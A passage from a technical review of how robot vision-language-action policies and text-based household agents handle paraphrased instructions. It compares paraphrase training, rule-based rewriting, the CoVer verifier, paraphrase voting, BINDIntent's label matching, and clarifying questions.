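Co-training gave no consistent advantage in this comparison. Magma's performance dropped less than the first π0's when the verb changed or the instruction included a negation, and slightly more when a description replaced the object's name. The version of π0 with the least robot data did best in every row of the table. But Magma is a different model and had no extra fine-tuning on Bridge, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of its language data.

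Approaching the right object is also a lenient measure of success. With a new verb, the Bridge-only π0 still approached the right object in nearly every episode, but task completion fell from 68.1% to 58.0%. A new word can apparently disrupt the rest of the movement even when the arm first moves toward the right object.

Kirouane and colleagues' Greek experiments suggest that exposure to more language isn't enough. A policy they started from a video model already adapted to Greek captions completed 13.6% of tasks in Greek and 79.2% in English, compared with 48.6% and 96.4% for a policy without this adaptation, though each figure comes from one run. Updating the text encoder during robot training also lowered success in Greek, which averaged 20.4% over three runs, compared with 61.3% when the encoder stayed frozen.

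*From Pixels to Actions* compared mixed and action-only training, as described earlier, but did not reword the instructions. A clean test would be to train one policy with and without the language data and give both versions the same paraphrases.

### Costs and tests on real robots

Training a policy that already works on paraphrases takes little money and computing time. Li and colleagues spent $7.25 on generating and checking paraphrases for all 40 LIBERO tasks. They then trained OpenVLA for a further 2,000 steps of eight samples each, which took about 23 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, plus 14 minutes to save the result. They needed no new demonstrations.

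GSR doesn't need paraphrases, but it has to train an action network from scratch. For VLA-Adapter, this took 50,000 steps of 64 samples on eight RTX 4090 GPUs, or 3.2 million samples compared with 16,000 for OpenVLA. The contrastive loss needs several versions of every prompt and an agent that learns by trial and error. All the experiments with it, including the comparisons, took 10,800 hours on A100 GPUs and 6,400 on older V100s.

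Success rates can't show which method is best, because the tests differ. The paraphrase-trained OpenVLA-OFT reached about 97% on Goal instructions that kept the objects' names, while GSR's scores come from LIBERO-Para, which often replaces those names. A developer could combine the two methods, and training on paraphrases with new object names would address the gap that both leave.

There is little evidence from real robots. Yin and Zhang tested GSR on a two-armed robot with six tasks and five attempts per instruction. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with the training wording and 40% with paraphrases, while the original VLA-Adapter never succeeded with either. The pilot shows that GSR could distinguish the tasks and the original could not, but it is a weak test of rewording. GSR failed three tasks on every attempt, and the whole difference between 50% and 40% comes from one instruction about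 the leftmost cube. The paraphrases were also mild, using "grasp" for "pick up". DIAL was tested in over 1,300 hardware trials, but only about 15 per policy used rephrased instructions.

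## Can rewording be handled at run time without retraining?

Many people who use a robot policy or a household agent cannot retrain it, because they have only its finished weights or access it through a remote service. They can still change its input text and choose among the actions it outputs.

The simplest approach replaces the user's sentence with the most similar training instruction. Li and colleagues matched sentences by their three-character sequences and found the right instruction for 95.5% of 1,398 LIBERO paraphrases. The figure fell to 75.7% for restructured sentences in the Spatial suite, whose tasks differ only in where a bowl stands. A wrong match is a serious error because it gives the policy another task's instruction. The method also fails whenever a user wants something that no training instruction describes.

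### Rules for rephrasing

Watts and Cui looked for rewording rules that would also apply to new tasks. They scored phrasings of eight simulated tasks by running π0 on each phrasing 36 times. For tasks they could not simulate, they measured how far π0's predicted gripper movement was from a human demonstration, a rougher measure that had a correlation of 0.54 with success. They then gave 5,453 scored phrasings to the language model Claude, which condensed them into rulebooks of 10 to 20 rules. One rule is "never swap a common noun for its sibling: keep 'plate', not 'dish'". Another is to keep "coke" and never use "cola", "soda" or "can", and a third is to change "onto" to "on" and "into" to "in".

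When a new request arrives, a vision-language model first reasons about it using a picture of the scene. A language model then rewrites the request according to the rules, and the policy receives the new version for the whole episode. The two calls take about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model, and the robot runs at its normal speed afterwards.

Watts and Cui tested the rules on twelve tasks they had not used as evidence for them. The ranges below cover three rewriting models: Claude, Gemini and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

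| Source of the requests | Success without rewriting | Relative gain from the rules | Relative gain over rewriting without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 24–27% | 23–29% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 20–25% | 6–11% |
| Written naturally by a model | 26.0% | 16–21% | 5–7% |

The gains are modest in percentage points. With Claude, success on people's requests rose by about five points to 28%, still below the 36.1% for the standard instructions. The last column shows that more than half of the gain on natural requests came from having a capable model restate them. Rewriting without the rules did not improve success on convoluted requests.

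In a second test, with π0.5 on LIBERO, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from the fine-tuning data and made no difference on other tasks. A few repairs produced much of the gain. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on phrases containing those words, but only about nine of the 200 test phrases did. The average therefore understates the benefit to a user who says "hot plate" and overstates it for most others.

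Fixed rules can't capture effects that depend on the task, such as the effect of adding "purple" to "eggplant". When Watts and Cui required rules to hold on every task, the resulting rulebook changed little and brought no improvement, so they asked for rules that help on average. The rules also describe how one policy behaves, so a different policy would probably need its own scored phrases. Collecting those requires a simulator or many recorded demonstrations. Watts and Cui have not tested the method on a real robot.

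### Checking actions at every step

With run-time verification, a system chooses the wording after the policy has proposed some movements. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called CoVer. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model writes eight versions of the request. At each decision, the policy proposes five short movement sequences per version, and CoVer scores all 40 against the camera image and the user's original words. The system picks the version with the highest average score, then carries out that version's highest-scoring sequence.

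CoVer learned from successful demonstrations only. Its training takes a batch of B demonstrations and computes a similarity sᵢⱼ between the image and instruction of demonstration i and the movement of demonstration j. One half of the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ],

which is small when an instruction matches its own movement better than the others in the batch. The other half does the same in reverse, starting from the movement. CoVer therefore needs no recordings of failures.

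π0 succeeded in 41.5% of episodes on deliberately difficult instructions for four familiar simulated tasks. Training it on rephrased instructions raised this to 44%, and adding CoVer to that model raised it to 65.5%. Watts and Cui tested the same combination on their twelve tasks, where CoVer lowered success. With CoVer, the model succeeded on 21.6% of convoluted requests and 22.8% of natural requests written by a model, each about three points lower than without it. On the standard instructions, CoVer lowered success from 36.1% to 26.4%.

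Watts and Cui reproduced the published baseline with the verifier switched off, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the result. They also checked that a different definition of success did not explain it. The two teams used different tasks and instructions, so CoVer's benefit may depend on those, but neither study shows which difference matters.

Verification also slows the robot. On one graphics card, π0.5 takes 56 milliseconds to propose one movement sequence, while proposing and checking 32 sequences takes 873 milliseconds. CoVer accounts for only 8 of those milliseconds, and π0.5's computation accounts for the rest.

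### Voting over paraphrases

A system could also do without a verifier and let the paraphrases vote. Language models often answer more accurately when developers sample several answers and keep the most common one. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for robots. They queried the policy with several wordings and carried out the medoid, which is the proposed movement with the smallest total distance to the others. (An average could be disastrous, because the average of a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right is a collision.)

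To explain when voting should help, they write the movement proposed for wording k as

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = a* + bₖ + εₖ.

Here a* is a correct movement, bₖ is the bias, meaning the constant error that wording k causes, and εₖ is random noise with an average of zero. If the noise is independent, the average Ā of K proposals has an expected squared error of

E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σₖ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σₖ E‖εₖ‖².

As K grows, the second term, the variance, shrinks, but the first shrinks only if the biases point in different directions and cancel. Suppose three paraphrases send the hand 2, 3 and 4 centimetres too far left, each with a noise variance of 1 cm². Averaging them gives an expected squared error of 3² + ⅓, or about 9.3 cm². A single query with an unbiased training instruction and the same noise has an expected squared error of 1 cm². The formula strictly applies to averages, but a medoid is still one of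 the same biased proposals.

The results for OpenVLA on the Spatial suite fit this account.

| What the policy carries out | Success | Difference from the training instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement for the training instruction | 85.6% | – |
| Medoid of four random samples for the training instruction | 86.4% | +0.8 |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% | −16.8 |
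| Medoid of four random samples for one paraphrase | 58.0% | −27.6 |
| Movement for the paraphrase with the highest model confidence | 57.6% | −28.0 |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% | −32.4 |
| Movement for one paraphrase | 47.6% | −38.0 |

Voting lowered the score by 16.8 points even when the training instruction was one of the four inputs, because the medoid came from a paraphrase in 72% of decisions. Without the training instruction, which a real system would not have, voting scored 32.4 points below the baseline. That was 5.6 points better than using one paraphrase, but the difference could be due to chance. Sampling repeatedly from one paraphrase gave a clearer gain of 10.4 points, so reducing noise helped, but most of the loss remained.

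For the stronger OpenVLA-OFT, voting made no clear difference on Spatial. On Goal, it lowered performance by 4.0 points with the training instruction included and by 6.8 points without it. Four queries took about three times as long as one.

The right movement may still be among the proposals. Kwok and colleagues found that when someone who already knew the human demonstration chose among the proposals, rewording the instruction produced a movement closer to that demonstration than repeated sampling did. Voting won't select the right movement when most of the wordings lead the policy to the same mistake.

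### From "novel" to "book"

Rewriting a user's words is easier for text-based household agents, because every object they can use has a written label. Kim and colleagues, who built ALFWorld-Para, designed BINDIntent to do this without calling a language model. Once the agent has probably found the right object, BINDIntent replaces the user's word with that object's label.

Suppose the user writes "put a novel in the end table", and the game calls these objects "book" and "sidetable". BINDIntent first extracts the two noun phrases. At every step it adds newly observed labels to a list and measures the distance between each phrase s and each label v,

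δ(s, v) = 1 − cos(E(s), E(v)),

where E gives a word's vector in Numberbatch, the collection that draws on a database of everyday facts. The closest label is the current best match. (To choose it, the program first subtracts the average vector of all observed labels, which removes what they have in common.)

An object labelled "novel" might be in a drawer the agent hasn't opened, so BINDIntent first accepts only exact matches. It then raises the distance limit by 0.04 per step, to 0.48 at step 12. For example, the agent might find no label within the limit before step 12, then reach a desk with a book, a newspaper and a pencil. Their distances from "novel", invented for this example, are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.46.

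The program next estimates the chance that an object it hasn't seen would be a worse match than the book. It assumes that distances follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities:

Pr(d > z) = exp[ −(z/η)^β ].

The scale η and shape β are unknown, so BINDIntent averages over all their possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the observed distances. For the three distances here, the chance p that one unseen candidate lies further away than the book comes to about 0.81. If k places remain unopened, and each might reveal one candidate, the chance that the book stays the best match is

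P = pᵏ.

P is a little over a quarter with six drawers unopened and roughly two-thirds with two. At each step, the program randomly decides whether to accept a match, so that the total probability of having accepted one equals the highest P so far. If it has not accepted the book when P rises from a quarter to two-thirds, it accepts it then with a probability of a little over a half.

BINDIntent matches "end table" separately, using the same process. If fewer than three labels are within the limit, there is too little data to fit the Weibull curve, so BINDIntent uses n/(n + k) instead, where n is the number of labels seen. With nine labels and six unopened drawers, this gives 9/(9 + 6), or 60%. Once the program has accepted both matches, the agent receives "put a book in the sidetable". If a closer label turns up later, BINDIntent switches to it.

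This raised success on synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 points across the eight agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table compares it with two alternatives for one of those agents and for a larger model that Kim and colleagues prompted but did not train.

| Method | GiGPO-7B, names kept | GiGPO-7B, synonyms | Qwen3-14B, names kept | Qwen3-14B, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 89.2% | 12.1% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
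| Closest label at once | 62.5% | 41.9% | 39.0% | 27.8% |
| The agent's own model picks a label or waits | 86.7% | 23.9% | 66.6% | 49.2% |
| BINDIntent | 88.9% | 57.6% | 73.3% | 52.8% |

Replacing words immediately greatly hurts performance on instructions that needed no change, because the agent may swap "book" for "newspaper" before it has found a book. BINDIntent mostly avoids this, though it lowered the scores of the three largest prompted models by about 3 to 4 points on the original names. Over all paraphrases, it raised GiGPO-7B's score from 61.8% to 77.4%, above that of a prompted model with 24 billion parameters (63.8%).

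The estimate of what is still hidden has little effect on the overall score. Kim and colleagues also ran a version that ignored unopened places and accepted any best match within the limit. GiGPO-7B then scored 77.2% over all paraphrases, almost the same as before, with 65.4% on synonyms and 85.5% with the original names. Most of the improvement evidently comes from slowly relaxing the limit. The Weibull estimate mainly helps users who already say "book", but makes the agent somewhat less successful for those who say "novel".

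### Rewrites that do harm

A rewriter can change what the user asked for. If a table holds a serving dish and a plate, a rule that turns "dish" into "plate" sends the robot to the wrong one. Automatic checks may miss such errors, as the disputed paraphrases in the voting study suggest. In simulation, the success test still checks the original task, so the gains reported above already account for failures caused by changed requests, but a robot in someone's kitchen has no such test.

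A rewrite that keeps the meaning can also make the policy perform worse. When Watts and Cui had models rewrite the standard instructions without the rules, success fell from 36.1% to 30.5%, although the size of the drop is uncertain because there were only twelve instructions.

One safeguard is to rewrite an instruction only when this is likely to help. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter vision-language model to give π0.5 new instructions as the scene changes. A second network uses the first camera image to predict how much this will improve on the original request. If the predicted improvement does not exceed a threshold, the system keeps the user's own words. The researchers collected cases in which rewriting had lowered success and set the threshold so that the predicted improvement exceeded it in only 10% of them. If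 new situations resemble those cases, the system will rewrite in at most about 10% of the situations where rewriting does harm.

In simulation, the threshold reduced how often the system rewrote when rewriting was harmful, from 38.9% to 9.3% of such cases. Average success was 70.9% when it always rewrote, 75.0% when it rewrote only if the predicted improvement was at least zero, and 76.0% with the stricter threshold. The guarantee doesn't hold in situations unlike those used to set the threshold, where a user would most want it. Some of the benefit comes from breaking a task into steps, so these figures don't measure tolerance of rewording alone. *Think Only When Needed* (2026) applies a similar principle to text that a robot retrieves from memory, using a gate that either admits the text in a standard form or restores the original instruction.

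### Borrowed knowledge of words

These rewriters rely on an outside source for what "hot plate" means, since the policy itself doesn't learn it, and the quality of that source limits how well they work. When Kim and colleagues replaced Numberbatch with a general-purpose sentence encoder, BINDIntent's gain on synonyms for GiGPO-7B fell from 45.5 to 23.0 points, probably because that encoder is worse at distinguishing synonyms from merely related words.

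The model that rewrites the instructions doesn't have to be large. Qwen3.5-9B applied the rephrasing rules about as well as Claude, and BINDIntent adds only 0.4 milliseconds per step. But a rewriter can only trigger behaviour the policy already has, and an error by either one can make the task fail. Developers also have to keep the rewriter matched to the policy, because a retrained policy may respond best to different wordings.

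### Asking the user

When a request could refer to several things, asking may be safer than guessing. If a wrong guess causes the user ten times as much trouble as answering a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. Kim and colleagues cite earlier systems that request help when they are uncertain, and others that use reinforcement learning to learn when to act and when to ask. All of these systems need a user who is available to answer. BINDIntent assumes that no one is available, and in the version where the agent's own model picked a label, it did so instead of asking the user. That version did worse overall than leaving the instruction unchanged for all four trained agents with 1.5 billion parameters.

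The agent also needs a reliable way to tell when it is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested whether disagreement between the movements proposed for different paraphrases predicts failure, using OpenVLA-OFT in scenes with an extra mug. Over the first seven decisions, a failing episode showed more disagreement than a successful one about 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A robot that used this disagreement to decide when to ask questions would often ask unnecessarily and often fail to ask before a mistake.

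A text agent can make better use of a clarifying question, because it can name what it has found. Asking "I've found a coffee cup. Is that the mug you meant?" could save it from opening three more cabinets. The same kind of question may not help a robot policy that fails on "hot plate". There is only one stove on the table, so the user's meaning is already clear, but the policy still needs an instruction that says "stove".
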